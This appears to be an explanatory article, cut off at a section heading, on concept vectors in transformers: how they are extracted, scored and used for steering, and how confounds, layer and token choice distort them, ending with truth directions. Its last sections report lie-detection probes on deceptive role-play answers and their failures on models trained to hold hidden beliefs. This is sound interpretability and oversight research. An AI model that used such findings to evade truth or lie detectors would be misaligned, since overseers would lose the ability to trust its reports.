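# Concept vectors in transformers: how they link activations to human concepts, and where they fail

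## What a concept vector is and how it is extracted

A concept vector is a direction in the space of a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, that researchers take to stand for a human concept such as truth, joy or toxicity. To find one, they run the network on examples with and without the concept, record the activations, and look for a direction that separates the two groups. They can then use the vector to detect the concept in a new text by measuring how far the text's activations lie along it. They can also add the vector to the activations while the network writes, which pushes the output towards the concept. The first concept vectors came from image classifiers, but most of the work now concerns transformers, the family of networks behind current language models.

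Concept vectors are appealing because a few hundred examples and some arithmetic are often enough to extract one, without retraining the model. They could also help detect things like deception or harmful intent without relying on what the model writes.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, so the list for "bank" can reflect an earlier "river". It also has a multilayer perceptron, which transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token that might come next.

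What passes from layer to layer is the residual stream, a term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use for the running list of numbers at each token. A layer reads from the list, computes something, and adds its result back in. At layer ℓ the list is therefore a plain sum:

h = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ

An activation is the list of numbers h that a model computes for one token at one layer. The list has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studies Gemma3-27B, a mid-sized open model from Google whose activations have 5,376 numbers. Geometrically, each activation is a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

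The additive design matters for concept vectors because whatever a layer writes into the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, and so does any vector a researcher adds. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. So there is no particular reason to expect the 700th number in the list to mean anything by itself. It is more natural to look for concepts in directions, which combine many of the numbers.

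### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent many concepts as directions in activation space. The idea is older than transformers. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that word pairs with the same relation differ by roughly the same vector, so that "King − Man + Woman" lands very close to "Queen". On 8,000 grammatical analogies, this arithmetic gave the right word almost 40% of the time, while guessing would be right a small fraction of a percent of the time. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, formalized the hypothesis. They start from pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen", and call the concept linear if the difference vectors of all such pairs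 point in a common direction. From this they prove that the direction can also be used to measure the concept. If the next word must be "king" or "queen", the log-odds between them are a linear function of the activation. Adding a matching direction in the space of contexts raises the probability of the concept without changing the probability of any other concept that can vary independently, such as whether the word has a capital letter.

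Park and colleagues checked 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, most of them grammatical, and found a common direction for all except the relation between a thing and its parts. When they added the male-to-female direction to the model's representation of "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" fell out of the top five.

This is good evidence, but for a narrower claim than people usually use it to support. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the theorems cover only the last layer, just before the model picks a word. Most concept vectors come from the middle layers, where experiments repeatedly find the clearest linear structure but nobody has proved that it should exist.

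The hypothesis that models represent all concepts as single directions is false. Lee and colleagues list work showing that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The weaker hypothesis that models represent some concepts this way is nearly impossible to refute, because any concept that fails the test can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues propose tying each claim to one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset. A small model trained on the board game Othello shows why the wording of the concept matters. Linear probes were right 62–75% of the time when classifying the piece on a square as black or white, but 99% of the time when classifying it as the current player's or the opponent's. The model had a direction for whose piece it was, rather than for its color, which researchers had looked for first.

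### Two recipes

The simplest way to get a vector is the difference in means. Average the activations of the examples with the concept, average those without it, and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the mean activation over the positive examples and μ₋ is the mean over the negative ones, all at the same layer. For example, *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses cases where a model went on to call an external tool as positive examples and cases where it did not as negative ones, with activations taken just before the model starts to reason. Random variation between examples averages out, but every systematic difference between the two sets remains, and this is the method's main weakness. If all the joyful stories in a training set take place at weddings, the setting is a confound, and the "joy" vector will partly represent weddings.

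The other common recipe trains a classifier. A linear probe assigns each activation a probability that the concept is present,

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The weights, scaled to length 1, then serve as the concept vector. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, treat these two recipes as the standard baselines. There are others. One runs principal component analysis on the differences between paired examples and keeps the direction along which they vary most.

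### Scoring and steering

To detect a concept, researchers take the dot product of an activation with the vector, usually after scaling the vector to length 1 (written v̂):

concept score = h · v̂ = h₁v̂₁ + h₂v̂₂ + … + h_d v̂_d

A high score counts as a sign of the concept, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or no. Steering uses the same vector the other way round and replaces the activation by

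h′ = h + αv

while the model generates text. A positive α pushes towards the concept and a negative one away from it. The size of α means little outside its own paper, because it depends on the length of the vector. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* mostly uses α = 4 with vectors whose average length is 4,664. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, instead rescale each vector to the typical length of an activation at that layer, and go no higher than 0.5.

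Suppose activations have two dimensions, with positive examples at (3,1) and (5,3) and negative examples at (1,1) and (1,3). The means are (4,2) and (1,2), so v = (4,2) − (1,2) = (3,0), and the unit direction is (1,0). Along this direction, the positives score 4 on average and the negatives 1, so the midpoint is 2.5. A new activation (4,5) scores 4 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 4, which is above the midpoint, so the detector classifies the concept as present. Steering the negative example (1,1) by two units adds 2 × (1,0) and gives (3,1), the same activation as one of the positive examples.

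Now fit a linear probe to the same four points by least squares. Its weights point along (2,−1). In the positive examples the two numbers rise together, and subtracting some of the second from the first cancels part of that spread, so the groups separate more cleanly relative to their scatter. But the verdict on the new activation changes. It scores 2 × 4 − 5 = 3, and the midpoint for this direction is also 3, so the probe has no opinion about a case that the difference in means calls clearly positive. (Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights would drift back towards (1,0) on these points, so even "the probe" is not a single vector.)

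Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same divergence in real networks. They planted artificial concepts in images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and compared each image with and without the concept to get its true direction. In every convolutional layer of the image classifier VGG16, the difference in means was closer to the true direction, while the probe's weights separated the two groups better. The weights pick up any feature that helps separate the groups, including features unrelated to the concept. That would suggest starting with probes for detection and differences in means for steering. Neither method removes confounds, though. If the French texts in a training set are mostly about men, both will mix some maleness into the vector for French.

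There is a further problem with reading a dot product as the amount of a concept, and it arises even if the hypothesis is true and the vector is perfect. Karlekar and colleagues write an activation as a sum of concept directions, h = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where b is a fixed baseline and each a gives the strength of one concept. With unit-length directions, the score for concept 1 is

(h − b) · v₁ = a₁ + a₂(v₂ · v₁) + a₃(v₃ · v₁) + …

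We want only a₁. The other terms vanish if all the other directions are perpendicular to v₁, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. Models can fit in far more directions if these overlap slightly; *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. But with overlap, each concept's score also depends on other concepts, so a text full of something related can score high even when the concept itself is absent.

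### What the recipes leave open

The researcher still has to make most of the decisions when applying each formula, starting with how many examples to use. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), an early method called Activation Addition subtracts the activations for a single pair of prompts, while its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages the differences over many pairs.

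Another choice in extracting the vector is the contrast class, the examples without the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* subtracts the average activation over 100 unrelated nouns. Scherbakov and colleagues instead use stories about the opposite of the concept. They argue that the pair defines the direction, so contrasting honesty with deception would give a different vector from contrasting it with tactlessness. It would be odd to call either one the real honesty vector.

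The choice of layer matters just as much. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) finds that the best layer for steering depends strongly on the concept, so a study that uses the same layer for every concept can make steering look unreliable even when a strong vector exists a few layers away.

A text also has many tokens, each with its own activation, so researchers have to pick one or average over several. For a concept such as "Jupiter", *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the activations at the word's own tokens. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses the activation at the last token of the prompt "Tell me about Jupiter", where attention may have carried information about the concept from earlier tokens. Scherbakov and colleagues average the activations over all the tokens of a story after the first 50.

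In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested how the choice of token affects steering for 512 concepts in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They kept the examples and the extraction algorithm fixed and varied only the token at which they read the activations. All four candidate tokens are at the end of the prompt, in the short header that announces the assistant's turn. The table gives the share of concepts they could steer successfully for each token position.

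| Type of concept | Marker that opens the header | The word "assistant" | Marker that closes the header | Line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 9.3% | 10.3% | 12.1% |
| Love of a place | 76.7% | 6.7% | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 24.7% | 62.5% | 33.4% |
| Academic experts | 36.3% | 13.5% | 54.7% | 33.9% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 78.8% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Average | 61.3% | 26.6% | 49.3% | 39.9% |

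These tokens are neighbours, and none of them has a meaning related to fears or moods. Yet moving from one to the next takes fears from 75% to 9%, and no column is best for every type. When Davarmanesh and colleagues chose the token separately for each layer, taking the one that paid most attention to the words that had introduced the concept, the average rose to 78.2%. They saw a similar pattern with difference in means and with ordinary linear probes. A failed concept vector is therefore rather weak evidence that the model has no direction for the concept, since the researcher may have read the activation at the wrong token.

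### Directions without labels

Both recipes need a person to name the concept in advance and to collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder goes the other way. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with almost all the f equal to zero

The training uses no labels. It rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the activation accurately while using few directions at a time, in the hope that each direction will correspond to one recognisable thing. People then look at the texts on which a direction is active and name it. Lee and colleagues mention early finds such as a direction for words beginning with "w" in a small model, and one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified the bridge direction, the model wrote about the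 bridge. The dictionary may not contain the concept a researcher wants, and researchers need to compare these directions directly with simpler methods to see how well they do.

### How to tell whether a vector works

Three measures come up often. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for the same direction. For the two vectors in the example above, (3,0) and (2,−1), it is 0.89. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the detector finds). It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low.

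Cosine similarity needs careful interpretation because, as Park and colleagues show, training does not determine the angles between word vectors in the final layer. Stretching the space and adjusting the rest of the model to match changes the cosines but not the outputs. AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when the concept is rare. For example, if a concept occurs in one token in a thousand, a detector that catches 90% of those tokens and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.96, assuming normally distributed scores. In a million tokens, it would find 900 of the 1,000 true cases and raise 99,900 false alarms, so fewer than one detection in a hundred would be right, and F1 would be below 0.02.

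Steering tests whether adding a vector to the model's activations changes its output. Lee and colleagues separate two questions: whether a concept can be read from an activation, and whether the model uses it to produce its output. A probe alone can answer only the first. A vector might detect a concept well but have no effect when added, or it might reliably change the output but detect the concept poorly.

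In the cases that follow, we need to check whether the human concept a vector is supposed to represent is present when the score is high, and whether the score is high whenever the concept is present.

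## Stripes in image classifiers, the first concept vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wanted to know whether a network that recognises zebras relies on their stripes. The usual tool at the time was the saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the network's output for one picture. A saliency map can highlight a zebra's flank, but it does not separate the stripes from the colour or the outline, and someone has to check the maps one by one. Kim and colleagues wanted one number for how much the network relies on a concept across a whole class of pictures, and they wanted it to work for any concept a user might choose, including those the network has no label for.

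### From striped pictures to a score

Kim and colleagues collected pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. They ran both sets through a convolutional network, in which small pattern detectors slide across the picture and produce a grid of activations, with one list of numbers for each position. They recorded the grid at one layer and flattened it into one long list per picture. Then they trained a linear probe to tell the two sets apart and used its weights as the vector for "striped". For one of their concepts, 30 pictures from an image search were enough.

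To find out whether the vector matters for zebras, they measured how the zebra output changes when the activation moves slightly along it. Write z(h) for the zebra output as a function of the activation h, and v̂ for the vector at length 1. The sensitivity is the derivative

S = ∇z(h) · v̂

which is the effect of steering with a vanishingly small α, divided by α. A positive S means that a slight push towards stripes makes the network more inclined to answer "zebra" for this picture. The TCAV score (short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. If S is positive for 83 out of 100 zebras, the score is 0.83. The size of S plays no role, so a class in which every picture responds very weakly still gets a perfect 1.

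Even two random sets of pictures will produce a vector, and a meaningless vector can get a high score by chance. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) notes that in the extreme case where the network is linear after the chosen layer, the derivative is the same for all pictures, so every vector scores exactly 0 or 1. To guard against chance scores, Kim and colleagues repeated the training many times, typically 500, with the same striped pictures and a new random set each time. They kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its average score differed from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. For example, the test removed "dotted", which had a high score for zebras in one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet.

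The test mainly guards against bad luck in the choice of random pictures. It cannot catch a confound in the striped pictures, because they are the same in every run. Also, with that many runs, an average of 0.52 could easily be statistically significant, even though a difference that small from 0.5 would hardly matter.

### What the scores showed

In GoogLeNet and a second classifier, Inception V3, the scores mostly matched common sense. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and huskies for dogsleds. Less welcome results were that the concept "female" had a high score for aprons and that predictions of ping-pong balls were sensitive to a concept for race. Arms mattered for dumbbells, which fitted an earlier finding that a network's representation of a dumbbell included an arm.

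Results like these are easy to believe, which makes them a poor test of the method. Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment where they could work out the answer independently. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption on each, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network that still did well must have been relying on the image. The networks relied on the image for cabs, however reliable the captions were, but for cucumbers this varied by network. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns. When 50 people tried to judge from saliency maps whether the image or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

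I put more weight on this experiment than on the zebra one, though telling a picture from its caption is much easier than telling stripes from everything that usually appears with them. In a medical application, a network graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm had a high score for grade 1, although doctors associate it with a higher grade. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, so the score pointed to a real error.

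### The choice of negative examples

The method might give a score of 0.7 with one set of random examples and 0.5 with another. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) kept the concept examples fixed and found that the variance of the vector, summed over its dimensions, falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Using four times as many random examples therefore halves the typical error. They proved this for logistic regression under mild conditions, with similar results for other classifiers and for the difference in means, and found about the same curve in experiments on images, text and tables.

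The TCAV score does not necessarily stabilize in the same way. It depends on the sign of each picture's sensitivity, and some sensitivities are so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector flips their sign. The variance of the score may therefore stay above zero however large N becomes. Averaging over s runs with separate random sets reduces the variance as 1/s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several runs of modest size for a stable score, but one large random set for a stable vector, which steering needs.

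Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat the vector itself as a random variable. For the difference in means, its average and covariance are

E[v] = μ₊ − μ₋ and Cov(v) = Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples and Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe how widely each group's activations spread. More random examples shrink only the last term. A typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled pictures, has about 50 examples. If both groups are equally spread out, going from 50 negatives to 5,000 only halves the variance, since almost all of what remains comes from the 50 positives.

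The formula for the average is more worrying, because μ₋ depends on the choice of contrast class however many examples there are. Schnoor and colleagues demonstrate the worst case with an attack on a small image classifier. They manipulate the vector so that the sensitivities of three classes move towards signs they chose in advance. The attack works on activations directly, so it does not show that an ordinary collection of photographs would shift the sensitivities this much.

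Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned a network to recognise melanoma and looked for concepts that dermatologists use, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. With random pictures as negatives, the classifiers for these concepts were right only 50–65% of the time. Using lesions where an expert had marked the feature as absent instead raised this to 60–75%. But the vectors for "regular" and "irregular" vascular structures, which ought to be opposites, were now more similar to each other than to any other concept, probably because they shared their negatives. Both vectors subtract the same average, so both partly mean "has visible vessels".

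Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful scores, although many scores agreed across layers and irregular features counted towards melanoma, as a dermatologist would hope. I think this is the most useful warning in their paper, because someone who looked only at the scores would have had no reason to doubt them.

### Red triangles

A concept's vector can also represent a second concept because the two often occur together in the network's training data. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. They generated pictures of simple shapes with various colours and textures, and trained networks on three versions of the dataset. In the first version, colour and shape were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The cosine similarity between the vectors for "red" and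 "triangle" rose with each version, and in the third it was close to the similarity between two "red" vectors from different runs.

They then computed scores for the class "striped triangles". In the network trained on data where colour and shape were independent, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high over several layers. In the network trained on data where only triangles could be red, "red" also scored high, although the class does not depend on colour. This network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used colour, and attribute the high score for "red" to the concept vector. I am not completely convinced, because red is evidence for a triangle in that dataset, and a network could give it some weight while still recognising every blue triangle. Either way, the score cannot distinguish sensitivity to red from sensitivity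 to triangles.

Concepts that exclude each other have the opposite problem. The vectors for red, blue and green had negative cosine similarities, so the "red" vector also meant "not blue" and "not green". Nicolson and colleagues attributed this to what the network had learned, but arithmetic may explain at least part of it. If we subtract the average over all pictures from the average for each of k colours, the k differences add up to zero, so they cannot all be perpendicular. If they have equal lengths and equal angles, the cosine between any two is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. Consistent with this, Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative similarities with six colours than with three. Their vectors came from classifiers rather than averages, so the formula need not hold exactly.

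They advise computing the similarities between the vectors for related concepts and comparing them with what one would expect. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the vector for "sidewalk" was close to those for "road", "bicycle" and "hedge". Many of the hedges in the example pictures stand beside a path, which would explain the unexpected similarity between "sidewalk" and "hedge".

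### Layers and positions

Nicolson and colleagues also asked whether vectors for the same concept at two layers do the same thing. Let f be the computation that leads from the earlier layer to the later one. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every input,

f(h + v₁) = f(h) + v₂

They prove that this is possible only if f is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats exactly along v₁. Real networks don't meet this condition. Many use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 0.5 to an input of 1 raises the output by 0.5, but adding it to an input of −1 leaves the output at zero, so no fixed v₂ can match both. In experiments, vectors for "striped" at different layers matched better than random vectors did, but an error remained even when they optimised v₂ to match.

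An inexact match might not matter much if the scores agreed, and usually they do. Nicolson and colleagues rated the agreement between layers from 0, for an even split between positive and negative influence, to 1, when all layers agreed. The average was 0.84 for the simple shapes and 0.87 for a selection of concepts in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. But at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority in 23% of cases for the shapes and 14% for ResNet-50. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, even though shape classifiers were more than 93% accurate at both. Vectors from different layers may represent different aspects of a concept. When Nicolson and colleagues generated images to match the "car" vector, they got boxy shapes at early layers and recognisable parts of cars at later ones.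 They recommend computing vectors at several layers, which reveals such conflicts but does not show which layer to rely on.

Position also matters, because flattening the grid gives every location in the picture its own entries in the vector. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the vector will mean "stripes on the left". To check for this, one can map the length of the vector's entries at each location. For "striped" in ResNet-50, the average map was even, but each vector's map was uneven in a way that changed with the random negatives.

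This can be useful when the question is about position. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and made separate vectors for stripes on each side. The left-hand vector had a high score for that class, while the right-hand vector's score often did not differ from chance.

### A good separator can point the wrong way

Even with perfect examples, the weights of a classifier need not point along the concept. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, whose timestamp experiment showed this in real networks, build on a two-dimensional example from Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*. Suppose every activation is

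h = y(1,0) + ε(1,1)

where y is the strength of the concept and ε is the strength of something unrelated. The concept lies along (1,0). A linear model with weights w gives

w · h = y w₁ + ε(w₁ + w₂)

To recover y and ignore ε, we need w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, so the best separator is (1,−1). Its cosine similarity with the concept direction is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The unrelated signal determines the separator's direction. If that signal lay along (2,1) instead, the concept direction would stay the same, but the best weights would be (1,−2) and the cosine similarity would fall to about 0.45.

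For detection this is exactly what we want, since (1,−1) returns y with no error, whereas scoring with the true direction (1,0) returns y + ε. Steering is another matter. The separator can be written as

(1,−1) = 2(1,0) − (1,1)

so adding it raises the concept by two units and also lowers the unrelated signal by one.

It can also distort a TCAV score. If an output depends only on ε, which is the second coordinate of h in this example, its gradient is (0,1). The true sensitivity to the concept is (0,1) · (1,0) = 0. The separator instead gives (0,1) · (1,−1) = −1 for every picture, so the TCAV score is 0, as if the concept always counted against the class. Repeating the training with new random pictures would not help, because each run would produce about the same separator. Pahde and colleagues ran a similar simulation, and the apparent sensitivity changed with the angle of the unrelated signal,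 although the model's output never depended on the concept.

Their remedy is to turn the regression around. Instead of predicting the label t from the activation, they predict each number in the activation from the label:

h ≈ t v + b, which gives v = Cov(h, t) / Var(t)

They call the result a pattern-based vector, after a distinction in brain imaging research between a "filter", which extracts a signal, and a "pattern", which describes how the signal appears in the data. In the example, y is the label and ε is unrelated to it, so ε drops out of the covariance, leaving (1,0). For yes-or-no labels, the formula reduces to the difference in means, so the simpler recipe fixes the problem with the more sophisticated one. This works only if the other signal is unrelated to the label. If ε tended to rise by 0.5 whenever y rose by 1, the pattern would be (1.5, 0.5), which includes some of the other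 signal.

Two researchers with the same data could also get noticeably different vectors, because the separator can depend on the training settings. Schnoor and colleagues show that ridge regression, a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, approaches the difference in means as the penalty grows, provided that the two groups are equally large. *Probing the Probes* (2025) adds that when a line separates the groups perfectly, its direction can depend on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

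Pahde and colleagues tested whether better directions help in practice. They used synthetic birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part such as the beak, so the concept for that part had to affect the prediction. In two of three convolutional networks, pattern-based vectors got the highest possible scores and classifier weights scored lower. In the third, all methods did equally well. They also tried to make networks unlearn a shortcut. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a training set, so the networks learned to associate timestamps with melanoma. They then fine-tuned the networks with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp vector. The table shows accuracy on test pictures that all carry a timestamp.

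| Network | No correction | Best classifier-based vector | Pattern-based vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet-50 | 51% | 69% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 67% | 72% |
| Vision transformer | 67% | 72% | 73% |

The gain is large in VGG16 and small elsewhere. In the vision transformer, which treats patches of a picture as tokens, it is one percentage point. When the shortcut was brightness in X-rays of children's hands, logistic regression did slightly better in the transformer, 62% to 61%.

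### What carries over to transformers

The problems with negative examples and entanglement carry over fully to transformers, because they come from the data and from subtracting one group from another, neither of which depends on the architecture. In language models, entanglement can also change with a word's context.

A vector for a language model usually has no separate entries for each position in the text, because researchers read one token or average over many. Position still matters, though, because Davarmanesh and colleagues found that the choice of token can decide whether steering works at all. The evidence for vision transformers is only preliminary. Nicolson and colleagues found that scores still differed between left and right, but much less than in ResNet-50.

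The residual stream should make layers more consistent, without making them fully so. If a layer adds F(h) to the stream, then a vector v added before it changes the stream after it by

v + [F(h + v) − F(h)]

The first term is the same for every input, while the expression in brackets depends on h. ResNet-50 has similar additive shortcuts, with a ReLU after each addition, and its concept vectors were still inconsistent across layers. Directions in language models also change with depth, so there is no reason to expect one vector to work at every layer.

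The gap between the direction that separates examples and the direction that points to the concept may be even larger in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the weights and patterns of 150 linear probes in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern and the difference in means were almost identical, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99, roughly as the algebra predicts. The probes' weights had a median similarity to the pattern of only 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen, far below the 0.71 of the two-dimensional example. The number of dimensions may be part of the reason. With a few hundred examples and several thousand dimensions, many directions separate the training examples perfectly, and most of them have little to do with the concept.

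## True and false statements

A direction for truth is especially hard to identify because truth is correlated with other properties of a statement. In a list of simple statements, the true ones tend to be more probable as text and to pair things that often occur together, such as Paris and France. A direction for either property would separate the true training examples from the false ones about as well as a direction for truth. Researchers want a direction for truth itself because it could reveal when a model writes something false even though its activations contain the right answer.

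### The first truth probes

In 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It takes pairs of statements of which one must be true and the other false, and looks for a direction that gives them consistent probabilities. Training minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

where p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) are the probabilities of truth for a statement and its negation. The first term pushes the two to add up to 1, and the second rules out giving 0.5 to both. Without labels, the method cannot tell which end of the direction means "true". Any other property that always differs within the pairs would also satisfy the formula.

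As Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) recount in *Truth is Universal*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) ran a model on statements about several topics, labeled true or false, and trained a small neural network on the activations. It classified new statements with high accuracy, but failed when Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into the statements. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the network had learned something that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere. Those statements were all affirmative, so a classifier could fit them by learning either "this is true" or "these two things belong together".

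### Linear structure and causal tests

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded with cleaner data, in which each set of simple statements follows one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They also included negated versions. They first looked for where LLaMA-2-13B represents whether a statement is true. They gave it the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and replaced its activations, one token and layer at a time, with those from the true claim that Toronto is in Canada. Replacements at the end of the statement, including the full stop, moved the model's output towards "true". Marks and Tegmark therefore read activations at the full stop, and most later studies of truth directions do the same.

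In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements formed visibly separate clusters, and probes transferred between topics. Probes trained on "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish translations. Text probability cannot explain these results. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model's most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. For negated translations, the correlation between a statement's probability and its truth was −0.89. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on such statements.

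Marks and Tegmark then steered the models by adding the truth vector to the activations of false translation statements, or subtracting it from those of true ones. They measured how much this changed the model's true-or-false answer. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated a false statement like a true one, or the reverse.

| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
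|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The two methods classified the translation statements about equally well but affected the smaller model's behaviour differently, so in that model a direction can separate examples well without pointing along the concept. The comparison is not quite even, though, because Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that, by that probe's own score, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. This makes the probe's vector only c times as long as the difference in means, where c is the cosine similarity between the difference in means and the probe's weights. Part of the probe's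 disadvantage may come from this shorter length.

A vector computed as the difference in mean activations between probable and improbable text detected truth poorly, but it still scored 0.70 at making the 13-billion-parameter model treat false statements as true. Probability and truth are correlated in the affirmative translation statements used for steering, so a vector can score well on this test without representing truth.

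### Two directions instead of one

Negation remained puzzling. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for cities and the one for negated cities were opposite in early layers, perpendicular further up, and aligned later still. Marks and Tegmark suspected a mixture of two features, truth and close association. Bürger and colleagues turned a similar idea into a formula. They approximate the activation for a statement as

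h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for statements of that topic and form, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both forms. The second direction, t_P, flips with negation.

For the city statements, the product τp is +1 when the city is in the named country and −1 when it isn't, whether or not the statement is negated. It is +1 for both "Paris is in France" (true, affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false, negated). So t_P is a direction for whether the things named in a statement belong together, much as Marks and Tegmark had guessed.

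A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds roughly t_G + t_P. In negated statements, going from false to true moves the activation along t_G − t_P, which changes the probe's score in proportion to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still works on negated statements. If the two are equally long, its accuracy on them is no better than chance, and if t_P is longer, it labels true ones false and false ones true. The failure Levinstein and Herrmann found is therefore compatible with the model having a general truth direction.

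Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions at layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used six topics and tested on whichever one they had left out of the fitting. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements well, while t_P had almost 0% accuracy on negated ones. When they added statements containing "and" and "or", they found no third direction of similar importance.

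Their full detector, based on t_G, was 94% accurate on new topics. Logistic regression trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements did just as well, so including negations in the training data was probably the more important remedy. On statements with "and" or "or", the full detector was 75% accurate and logistic regression 70%. The gap was larger for lies in role-play, such as an estate agent hiding termites from a buyer, where the detector was 95% accurate and logistic regression 79%. That test had only 104 replies, which one of the researchers had sorted by hand.

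Later tests of lie detection have been less encouraging. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin, Bürger and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 answers from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the probes failed. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found that lie detectors' performance improved with model capability across 31 models but dropped sharply on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

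The general direction works better for plain statements. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted it on Qwen3-32B and applied it to 15 models, where its median AUROC was 0.96. But at a 1% false positive rate, it typically detected only half of the positive cases.

### Logical forms and answers to questions

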